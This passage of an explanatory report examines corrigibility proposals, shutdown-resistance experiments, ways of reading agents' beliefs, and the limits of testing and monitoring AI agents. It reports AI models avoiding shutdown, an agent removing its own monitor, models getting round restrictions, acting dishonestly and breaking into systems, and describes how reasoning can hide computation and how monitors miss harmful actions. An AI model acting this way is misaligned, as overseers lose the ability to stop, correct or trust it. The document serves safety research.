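A trial period can fail too. Carey describes an agent that obeys at first and starts deciding for itself only once it can predict the person's orders accurately. Suppose the database agent's model has a single action, "remove", that covers both archiving and deleting. If the owner always tells it to archive, the agent predicts "remove" every time and passes the trial with a perfect score, but it may then delete everything when it works alone.

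Carey therefore recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the agent. The agent should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it, even if its goals or beliefs contain large errors. Carey thought such a module was feasible but did not build one.

### Nayebi's ranked values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference something the agent values in itself. The agent receives five separate scores, in order of priority:

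1. waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that prevent a gain on the task from making up for a failure to defer. Suppose the task score ranges from −1,000 to 1,000 and has a weight of 1. Acting without approval can then improve it by at most 2,000, however sure the agent is that it is right. The agent will wait if waiting adds more to the total than 2,000 plus the most it could gain on truthfulness and caution by acting.

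Nayebi proves that in a game with one round, an ideal agent with suitable weights always waits for approval when it can, and also meets the other three safety requirements. The agent waits whether it is confident or doubtful, which solves the problem in the off-switch game. However, it asks before every action, so for the database company it is no better than a gate that sends every deletion to a person.

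Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good result. For that, Nayebi must also assume that shutting down is not itself harmful on average and that the person blocks every action that looks worse than shutting down. The person judges partly by the agent's messages, so if the agent sincerely writes that the bookings table is an unused copy, even a careful owner may approve the deletion. Nayebi scores truthfulness against the facts, and an ideal agent could avoid false statements by reporting only what it has observed. But a trained agent with a false belief may not know which statements to leave out.

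The scores for the off switch and for irreversible effects depend directly on the agent's beliefs. The switch score, for example, is

−|probability that the switch works before the action − probability that it works afterwards|,

where both probabilities are the agent's own. An agent that believes a program has nothing to do with the switch will see no penalty for stopping that program. The OpenAI agent that removed its own monitor while copying code may have made this kind of mistake.

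### How much error Nayebi's theorems allow

Developers would have to train a model to estimate these scores, and its estimates would contain errors. In the game with one round, Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most

*C* × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where *C* is smaller when the weights leave wider safety margins. The model error here is the largest error in any possible situation, so a low average is not enough. One unusual situation that the model scores badly could break the condition, and nobody can test every situation. Multiplying all the weights by 100 would widen the margins, but it would also multiply the effect of errors in the scores.

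Nayebi extends the theorem to agents that act over many rounds, but the conditions are so strict that it says little about real agents. The proof uses a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each round of delay. Let *M* be the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task score. The theorem requires every safety margin to be greater than 2*M*γ / (1 − γ). The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always smaller than that score's own weight, *w*. The other three safety weights are each larger than *w*, so *M* is more than 4*w*. The condition can therefore hold only if

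8γ / (1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9.

An agent that meets this condition values a reward two rounds away at less than 1/81 of an immediate one, so it could hardly plan a long job. The limit on failures also weakens very quickly as rounds are added. With γ at 0.1 and ten rounds, the limit includes a factor of about 1.1 billion, so the errors would have to be almost zero.

Nayebi suggests ways to compute each score for current language models, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. But the paper's results are theorems about agents that maximize the scores, and Nayebi doesn't test whether training produces such agents.

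### Agents that do not care when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, aims more narrowly for an agent that does not resist shutdown even if its other goals are bad. Thornley offers this as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

The idea is to train the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one run to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. If two runs both end at noon, the database agent might always choose the one in which it tidies five tables over the one in which it tidies four. But it would choose at random between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends at one o'clock, however much it would achieve in either.

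Thornley argues that such an agent would rarely choose between definite lengths of time before shutdown, because whatever it does, it might be shut down early or late. This answers the concern that the agent would be likely to resist shutdown half the time. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to make paperclips can allow shutdown or use up one paperclip to resist it.

| Choice | If shut down early | If shut down late | Average paperclips |
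|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares outcomes only when shutdown happens at the same time, early or late, and in both cases allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip. Thornley proves that an agent with these preferences will never give up anything to change when it stops, assuming that it won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Thornley compares the agent to a customer who likes all the flavours on an ice cream shop's prize wheel and so has no reason to bribe the seller to rig it.

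This agent doesn't need to doubt its goals, but its beliefs still matter, because it must give some probability to every length of run, whatever it does. If it were certain that allowing shutdown would end its run at noon and resisting would end it at one o'clock, it might choose between them at random. Thornley argues that competent agents will avoid such certainty, because no later evidence could correct it. Trained models may not always avoid it.

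The agent must also believe that resisting shutdown would hinder its work. Suppose the database agent thinks that closing a certain program will free memory and let it tidy more tables, no matter how long the agent runs. It will close the program, even though it isn't trying to avoid shutdown. If that program receives the company's stop commands, the company loses control of the agent. The proposal also doesn't make the agent ask before it acts, so if the agent is sure that a live table is a copy, it will still delete the table.

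### Training experiments

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train these preferences. An agent repeats a task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and earns less for choosing the same length of run repeatedly. On attempt *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where λ is between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, repeating the first choice on the second attempt multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. Since the agent cannot remember what it chose, it does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that an agent that maximizes this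 reward splits its choices evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible in each.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to larger agents and tested them on tasks they had not seen in training. Some were simple agents that collected coins on small grids with a button that delayed shutdown. They scored about 0.75 with one training algorithm and 0.77 with another on a measure of randomness that runs from 0 to 1. Their share of the available coins was also 11% and 18% higher than that of agents with ordinary training, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids.

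The June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 2,048 prompts that offered a choice between definite run lengths. The researchers then tested the models on 500 prompts of a different kind, in which a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for every run length. An agent that met the conditions of Thornley's theorem would never do this.

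| Result | Qwen, before and after training | Llama, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run when lengths were definite | 0.995 → 0.487 | 0.789 → 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Prompts on which paying was the most likely choice | 59% → 0.6% | 53% → 0% |

The training clearly affected choices it had not directly covered, but it did not produce the ideal agent. If a model had a 30% chance of giving something up to delay shutdown on each of ten independent occasions, it would do so at least once 97% of the time. A model that always took its most likely option would do much better. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to affect its shutdown time even when doing so would improve its score for every length. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, training reduced how often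 the model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

The prompts set out how each choice would affect shutdown, so these experiments do not show whether a model would notice that closing a program blocks a stop command. They also tested only single choices, not long tasks. In a comment on the June version, Thornley accepted that the preferences alone do not stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley expects exact copies to share the original's preferences, and expects people to notice attempts to create different agents because the original would not give anything up to hide those attempts.

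### Recognising a genuine command

An agent may keep working after a stop command because it has misunderstood what people want. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models at the time, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown should have priority over everything else.

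Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, which was to ask for the next problem as usual, and the models stopped resisting. Thorstad takes this as a reason to doubt that the original results are strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear. On that reading, many of the models had a mistaken belief about authorisation, because they had two conflicting instructions and thought that finishing the problems mattered more.

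A clear instruction to stop can fail if the agent doubts that it is genuine. The agent could obey every such message, but then anyone who can send it text could interrupt its work. If it checks who sent the message, its obedience depends on a belief about the sender. Mythos 5 sometimes decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors. An agent that believed this about its operator could dismiss a real stop command as part of a staged exercise. The off-switch game and Nayebi's theorems leave this problem out because they assume one person whose answer always arrives and always counts.

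The same problem affects approval. An agent that waits for a reply may mistake an automatic acknowledgement for the owner's consent. To avoid relying on the agent's judgement, the company can have separate software check who sent each approval, block the action until a valid one arrives, and end the agent's process on command. This is close to the module Carey recommended. It works whatever the agent believes, as long as the agent cannot act through another account or leave a copy of itself running elsewhere.

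## Whether beliefs can be read and whether they determine actions

Many safeguards depend on knowing what an agent believes, though a program that ends the agent's process on command does not. A monitor for agents that think they are in a simulation has to read that belief correctly. Xu and colleagues' plan to make beliefs safe also requires beliefs to control actions, because an agent's knowing that a table is live doesn't help a company if the agent deletes it anyway. Researchers can measure a belief by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, probing its internal activity, or inferring the belief from what the model does. Each method gives useful information about some models, but beliefs seem to determine actions less reliably than these safeguards require.

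### Asking the model

Asking a model for a probability is an easy way to read its beliefs, and it works surprisingly well on the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder asked about each of their cases in 16 ways. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of an estimate based on all the other answers. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less informative, and these models often required more certainty before acting when a question was framed as a bet, even though the stakes were the same.

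An agent works under different conditions from a model answering questions. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises safety tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In the paper's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will retire it tomorrow and has to answer whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to learn this from one email among others about lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy, and nobody would list its options. It would also act through tools, get feedback over many steps, and run inside software, called a scaffold, that gives it memory and prompts it to plan.

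Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that a model's answers may not predict what it does as an agent. Small changes in wording often change a model's answers, and models that refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out as agents. In one experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They accept that this evidence is preliminary and that nobody has settled how well answers predict what agents do.

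This criticism is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's result. They used a model's answers to some questions to predict its answers to others, and every question in a case came with the same description. The 90% figure therefore shows that a strong model's answers are consistent with each other, but not that they would predict what an agent does when it has to find out for itself that a table is live. A question can also draw an agent's attention to something it had never considered, as may have happened when Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had authorised its attack.

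### Reading the written reasoning

An agent writes its reasoning while it works, so a monitor can read it without interrupting. But the text may not reflect the computation behind the action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The model may justify an answer it has already reached, compute something the words don't describe while it writes, or hide information in its choice of words. Researchers test for these problems by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, by altering parts of the reasoning, and by rewording it. No single test catches all three problems, and none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes results from a full set of these tests.

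Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason mentioned the planted hints they relied on less than 20% of the time in their written reasoning, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Defenders of written reasoning reasonably replied that models could often answer these questions without reasoning, so the text may have been an afterthought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews the evidence and reports that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to answer.

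Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested that reply on hard problems, such as choosing among ten thyroid diagnoses. They used cases that the model had less than a 1% chance of getting right without reasoning. They removed one fact from the patient's record and compared many samples of the model's reasoning with and without that fact. If a model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, sex must have influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers.

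The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct thyroid diagnoses made by the model Qwen3-8B, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. In its reasoning, the model almost never gave either fact as a reason. When Bürger and colleagues added the fact only after the model had settled on an answer, this reproduced 7% of the first effect and 14% of the second. The facts seem to have worked mostly by influencing the reasoning as the model wrote it.

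The tasks were harmless and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to leading agents. Bürger and colleagues suspect that an influence becomes visible when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. If so, written reasoning should reveal a belief that an agent works out at length, as Anthropic's internal model did when it used 50,000 tokens to consider whether the internet was real. But it might not reveal that the word "test" in a table's name had made deletion more likely.

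The newest models may be harder to read. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. The model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what its reasoning contains. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their own recent models, though Google DeepMind still describes its model's reasoning as legible and informative. OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text.

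### Probing internal activity

To build a probe, a company could record an agent's activations as it looks at thousands of tables, label each recording "live" or "copy", and train a small program to tell them apart. The probe's output wouldn't depend on what the agent says. But because the labels describe the tables rather than the agent's beliefs about them, the probe learns to find information about whether a table is actually live. It may therefore fail when the agent is mistaken, which is when the company most needs it.

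Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by tracking two rival answers regardless of which is true. For example, they might tell a model that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. As the model reasons, they copy its internal states into a separate run with a neutral prompt and see whether that run mentions Paris or New York. The more often an answer appears, the stronger they take the belief to be. The false answer grew stronger when the prompt attributed it to an encyclopedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post, as one would expect of a belief. However, the method finds only beliefs that have a name and that researchers thought to look for.

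A model's internal activity may also help people judge its written reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on this activity to detect where the written reasoning departs from the model's computation.

None of this shows that a model uses the information a probe finds. A hospital's computer may store every patient's date of birth even though the program that orders lunches never uses it. To find out whether information affects what a model does, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model acts differently.

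### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Smolin and Wilder's main method needs no access to the model's internals. They represent the model's belief in each case by one number, *z*, between 0 and 1. For a decision such as whether to screen a patient, they assume that

logit(probability of screening) = α + β × logit(*z*), with β > 0,

where logit(*x*) means ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)]. The values of α and β belong to the question, and *z* belongs to the case. A stronger belief that the patient is ill therefore always makes screening more likely. If a model screens half the patients to whom it gives a 10% chance of disease, and β is 2, it will screen about 84% of those to whom it gives a 20% chance.

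The researchers fitted α and β on one set of cases and tested the formula on others. A model that contradicted itself would fail this test, because no single number would fit its answers. For the most capable models, *z* explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers being predicted. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. The formula also predicted answers fairly well for fields and ways of framing a decision that were left out of the fitting.

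Many of the prompts stated how bad each kind of error would be, which made it easier to separate the model's beliefs from its values. The database agent has no such information, so its deletions would be harder to interpret. The method also needs many choices to analyze, and a company can't let its agent risk deleting live tables to collect them.

### Belief and action in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's beliefs and values separately and compares both with its actions. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It had to cross a 9×9 grid with walls, collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions, with no memory of earlier steps. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 recorded attempts.

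They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. With both estimates, they could work out how much value a move lost and divide the loss into two parts:

total loss = belief–action gap + value of better information.

The belief–action gap is the difference between the best move given the agent's beliefs and the move it made. The value of better information is how much more the agent could expect to gain if it knew its exact situation before choosing.

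Suppose the database agent is 98% sure that a table is a copy and deletes it. By the earlier figures, asking is worth 0.9 and deleting is worth −19.02, so the belief–action gap is 19.92. An agent that knew the truth would delete the copies and ask about the live tables, which is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.998 on average. That is only 0.098 more than always asking, so almost all of the loss comes from the agent failing to act on a belief it already has.

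Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities before the agent had reasoned, by forcing it to move at once, and again after it had finished.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of better information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

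Reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs, but it did not make those beliefs more precise. In situations outside their training data, the probes decoded the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards. This may be because the later probes read only the last three tokens of the reasoning, when the agent had already chosen a move and had less need for information about its position.

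The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among the four directions would give 25%. If the inferred values are wrong, a sensible move can look like a failure to act on a belief. The better fit after reasoning may therefore explain part of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268.

Other evidence in the study doesn't depend on the inferred values. In three decisions, the agent tried to walk into a wall, although it correctly said the way was blocked when the researchers asked it separately. They also paused the agent's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, usually by about 500 tokens.

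In a smaller sample, Okcu and colleagues asked about six facts at each pause, such as whether there was a wall to the left. The agent's preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the answers turned from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those changes. The agent switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times. In 66 of these switches it had all six facts right throughout, so a monitor that checked only those facts would have found nothing wrong. Still, including the answers modestly improved predictions of when the agent was about to abandon a good move.

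### Editing the reasoning and editing internal states

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's choice by interrupting its reasoning and adding a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct. When the agent gave a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made, the sentence switched its preference every time. When that probability was 95% or more, the sentence still worked in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference only 9.6% of the time. Reasoning copied from a different decision also pulled the agent towards the move made in that decision, although the grid had not changed.

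Changing the agent's internal activity had far less effect. The researchers changed the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where they could read fairly accurately how settled the choice was. Pushing these activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all of them at one layer with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

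These experiments don't show that the agent's beliefs had no effect on its moves. The probe at that place measured how settled the choice was, not where the agent believed it was, and the added sentence recommended a move instead of correcting a fact. Neither experiment changed only a belief about the grid. The researchers also had no internal edit already known to work on this model, so their tools may be at fault.

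Even so, a company can't assume that an agent will use what it represents. Its database agent could represent a table as live, as shown by a probe, and still delete it. Correcting an agent's false belief could also leave its action unchanged, particularly if it had already settled on a choice. Implanted beliefs can fail in a similar way. A model can defend one in conversation, yet later training can affect the model as if it didn't hold that belief.

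Xu and colleagues' test for safe beliefs assumes that the agent ends up taking the best action its beliefs support, but an agent with a belief–action gap may do something that none of its beliefs would justify. The off-switch game has the same weakness, because it relies on an uncertain agent to act on its uncertainty. The gap doesn't affect a verified gate. A cautious predictor must make accurate estimates, but it doesn't have to act on them, because a separate gate does.

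### Reasons to expect a stronger link

The agent in the grid was far weaker than today's leading models, and Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models act more consistently on a single belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also have causal evidence. While a model reasoned, they strengthened its internal representation of the answer it was not going to give. This moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and noise had no similar effect. But this shift doesn't always change the answer, and the models were answering questions about facts and pronouns, not taking actions. In Anthropic's re-runs, one sentence about the target being real stopped the internal model every time, which suggests that a belief stated in an agent's reasoning can govern serious actions.

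Developers may also be able to strengthen the link between beliefs and actions. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that uses explicit beliefs to predict actions. Reversing its confident beliefs without changing its observations greatly changed its predictions, but reversing uncertain beliefs had very little effect. Ordinary language models have no such component, but developers could train them to act as their reasoning implies. *Position* (2026) suggests changing whichever factor was decisive in the model's stated reasoning, checking whether its behaviour changes to match, and training it for consistency.

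A stronger link between an agent's beliefs and its actions would make monitoring easier but also make false beliefs more dangerous. For example, if an agent that reliably acts on its beliefs is asked to delete a copy of a table, it will delete the live table if it mistakes it for the copy.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could give an agent long maintenance jobs in a sealed copy of a company's systems, with some tables mislabelled so that the agent forms false beliefs about them. They would look for the internal state that represents a table as live, and check that it matches what the agent believes both when the agent is right and when it is wrong. Then, before the agent had settled on a choice, they would change only that state, without altering anything the agent had read or written so far, and count how often it deleted the table.

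A test of whether a belief controls an agent's choice needs an internal edit that is already known to be able to change that choice. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) had no such edit. In a planned check of their method, the researchers pushed a model towards a different answer, but the answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they rightly drew no conclusion about whether the information they had decoded controlled the model. Random edits of the same size, and edits to unrelated beliefs, would show whether any disturbance was enough to stop a deletion.

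Varying the stated stakes would help separate belief from value, because an agent that acts on its beliefs should need more confidence to delete a table when a mistake would do more harm. If deletions followed the edited belief in this way across several models and scaffolds, monitors that read beliefs would have a sound basis. If agents kept deleting tables that they represented as live, developers would do better to work on gates.

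The readings would also have to become much more precise. The database agent should ask when it is 98% sure and may delete when it is 99.999% sure, so a monitor has to tell those two states apart. In the grid world, after the agent had reasoned, the probe was wrong more than one time in ten about whether a door was open.

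## How much testing and monitoring can show

A company that can neither prove its agent safe nor read its beliefs precisely enough can still test the agent many times and monitor its work. This gives some evidence of how often the agent does harm, whatever it believes. Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have worked out how much reliability such evidence can establish, and it is often much less than they need.

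### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the database agent wrongly deletes live data with probability *p* on each request, and that the requests are independent. Its chance of handling *n* requests without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, *n* trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is no higher than about 3%.

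The database company wants fewer than one wrong deletion in 100,000 requests, so it needs about 300,000 trials with no wrong deletions. Testing for a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million such trials, or 4.7 million if the agent fails once. At ten minutes each, 3 million trials would take one agent 57 years, but a thousand copies could finish them in three weeks.

Aircraft engineers have a much harder target. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 computers running side by side, they would still wait 114 years.

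*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a rule for someone who initially knows nothing about a program's reliability. If the program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of failing within the next 1,000. Someone who expects a million hours without failure after only 1,000 hours of testing must have more or less believed that before testing began. A developer's record rarely justifies such a belief. By a similar rule, if eight earlier products all met their target, the chance that the ninth will is only 9 in 10, even assuming it is like the others.

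Computers have since made long tests easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software works and judges each result correctly. Another AI model often judges an agent's results. If that model notices only half of the wrong deletions, the company needs 6 million clean trials instead of 3 million. If it never notices a certain kind of wrong deletion because it makes the same mistake as the agent, no number of trials will reveal that kind.

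Fixing failures as they appear helps less over time because the most frequent faults tend to show up first, and the remaining ones take longer to find. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed in 1993, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a model may change behaviour unrelated to the failure, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials starts again from zero.

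### When the tests differ from real work

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the work the agent will do. Suppose one real request in 1,000 involves a live table with a misleading name, and the agent wrongly deletes one in ten of those tables. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. If the tests contain no misleading names, the agent may pass 3 million of them, and the company will conclude that the rate is below one in a million.

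Repeating the same tests doesn't help much. If failures depend mainly on the task, running 300 tasks 10,000 times each is closer to 300 independent trials than to 3 million, and can rule out only failure rates above 1%.

Tests show less about an agent that can tell them from real work. Suppose it recognises 99% of the tests and is more careful in them. Only 30,000 of the 3 million trials then show what it does when it takes the work to be real, and they support a limit of one in 10,000. In practice the company wouldn't know which 30,000 they were. Tests can also overstate the risk, since an agent that dismisses harm in simulations may behave worse in tests than in use.

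Some behaviour appears only in long, realistic work. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely as an agent. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had been worried about long jobs on connected systems, which were hard to test in advance. This is a good reason to keep monitoring an agent after it passes its tests.

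### A monitor on a million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and 10 of those actions are harmful. A monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it misses one harmful action every ten days. It raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so about 1% of its alarms are real.

Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each takes 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. If these reviewers get used to false alarms and dismiss one real alarm in ten, they let through about one harmful action a day, ten times as many as the monitor misses.

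The monitor misses far more harmful cases if it can share the agent's mistake, as the monitor that believed Mythos 5 did. Suppose it accepts the agent's mistaken premise in half of the ten harmful cases each day. It then misses those five, plus 1% of the other five, for an average of 5.05 a day. Raising its detection rate on the other five from 99% to 99.9% would reduce that average only to 5.005.

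The company cannot learn the detection rate from the alarms alone, because nobody knows how many harmful actions raised no alarm. It could plant known harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches. By the 3/*n* rule, the monitor must catch all 300 of 300 planted actions to support a claim that it detects 99%. The planted cases must also resemble real ones, including those where the agent sincerely believes it is doing nothing wrong. Performance can vary greatly between kinds of cases, as it did when Anthropic tried the gate in Claude Code's auto mode on its own incidents.

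Reviewers could check a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm. But if agents take a million actions a day and the monitor misses one harmful action every ten days, only about one action in ten million is a missed harmful one. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, reviewers would have to check about 30 million actions without finding a harmful one.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. Those limits are equivalent to 100 cases of getting round restrictions and two of clear dishonesty per million outputs, and the figures cover only what the monitoring found.

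### When a second monitor helps

If one monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and another also misses 1%, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that the pair misses 0.01%. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If a second monitor misses 1% of harmful actions overall, its miss rate on the actions the first monitor missed is also 1% only if the two monitors' failures are independent. If they always miss the same actions, that rate is 100%, and the second monitor adds nothing.

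Engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe a test of this idea by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Two monitors may miss the same harmful actions because the people who built them made the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even without shared mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and each monitor misses half of these and none of the rest. Each then misses 1% of all harmful actions. Even if their errors on any given hard case are independent, both miss a quarter of the hard cases, or 0.5% of all harmful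 actions. This is 50 times the 0.01% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

The table applies this to the company with 10 harmful actions a day. An alarm from either monitor counts, so a second monitor can double the false alarms.

| Monitoring | Harmful actions missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.1 | about 1,000 |
| One monitor that accepts the agent's premise in half of the harmful cases | about 5 | about 1,000 |
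| Two monitors with independent failures | 0.001 | about 2,000 |
| Two monitors that find the same cases hard | 0.05 | up to 2,000 |
| Two monitors that accept the agent's premise in the same half of cases | about 5 | up to 2,000 |

A short test can't show whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see it happen. To show that a pair of monitors misses no more than 0.01% of harmful cases, testers would need about 30,000 such cases, with at least one monitor raising an alarm in every case.

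A company can still make shared failures less likely by using safeguards that rely on different evidence. For example, two AI models that read the same transcript may both be misled by a false label in it, but a daily limit on how many tables an agent may delete applies regardless of the label.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is also safer when one layer is simple enough that it may have no faults. Suppose the company is 99% sure that its gate will never let a command delete a protected table. The gate either has a fault or doesn't, regardless of the command, so a command that is hard for the monitor to judge is no more likely to meet a faulty gate. If the monitor misses 1% of harmful commands, at most about 0.01% should get past both, provided that the company's doubts about the gate and the monitor have separate causes. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini recommended collecting evidence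 that a program is perfect, partly because such evidence can support arguments about pairs of layers like this one.

### Stopping an action and finding it afterwards

A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect can prevent harm, but each false alarm interrupts useful work. If the company's monitor worked this way, it would wrongly stop 1,000 actions a day. False alarms from a monitor that checks the records later take up only the reviewers' time, so the company can make that monitor more sensitive. A later check can also use evidence that did not exist when the agent acted, such as a complaint from a customer whose bookings have disappeared.

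Detecting a harmful action after it happens does not prevent it, but detection is still useful if somebody can reverse the action or stop the actions that would follow. If a company keeps deleted tables for 30 days, a review within that time can save the data. At PocketOS, only a check before the action would have come in time.

Detection can also take much longer than planned. Anthropic didn't find the January break-in by its early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that guarded against help with chemical and biological weapons. A monitor that isn't running looks the same as one that finds nothing, because neither raises an alarm. Testing the monitor every day with a known harmful case would reveal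 such a gap quickly.

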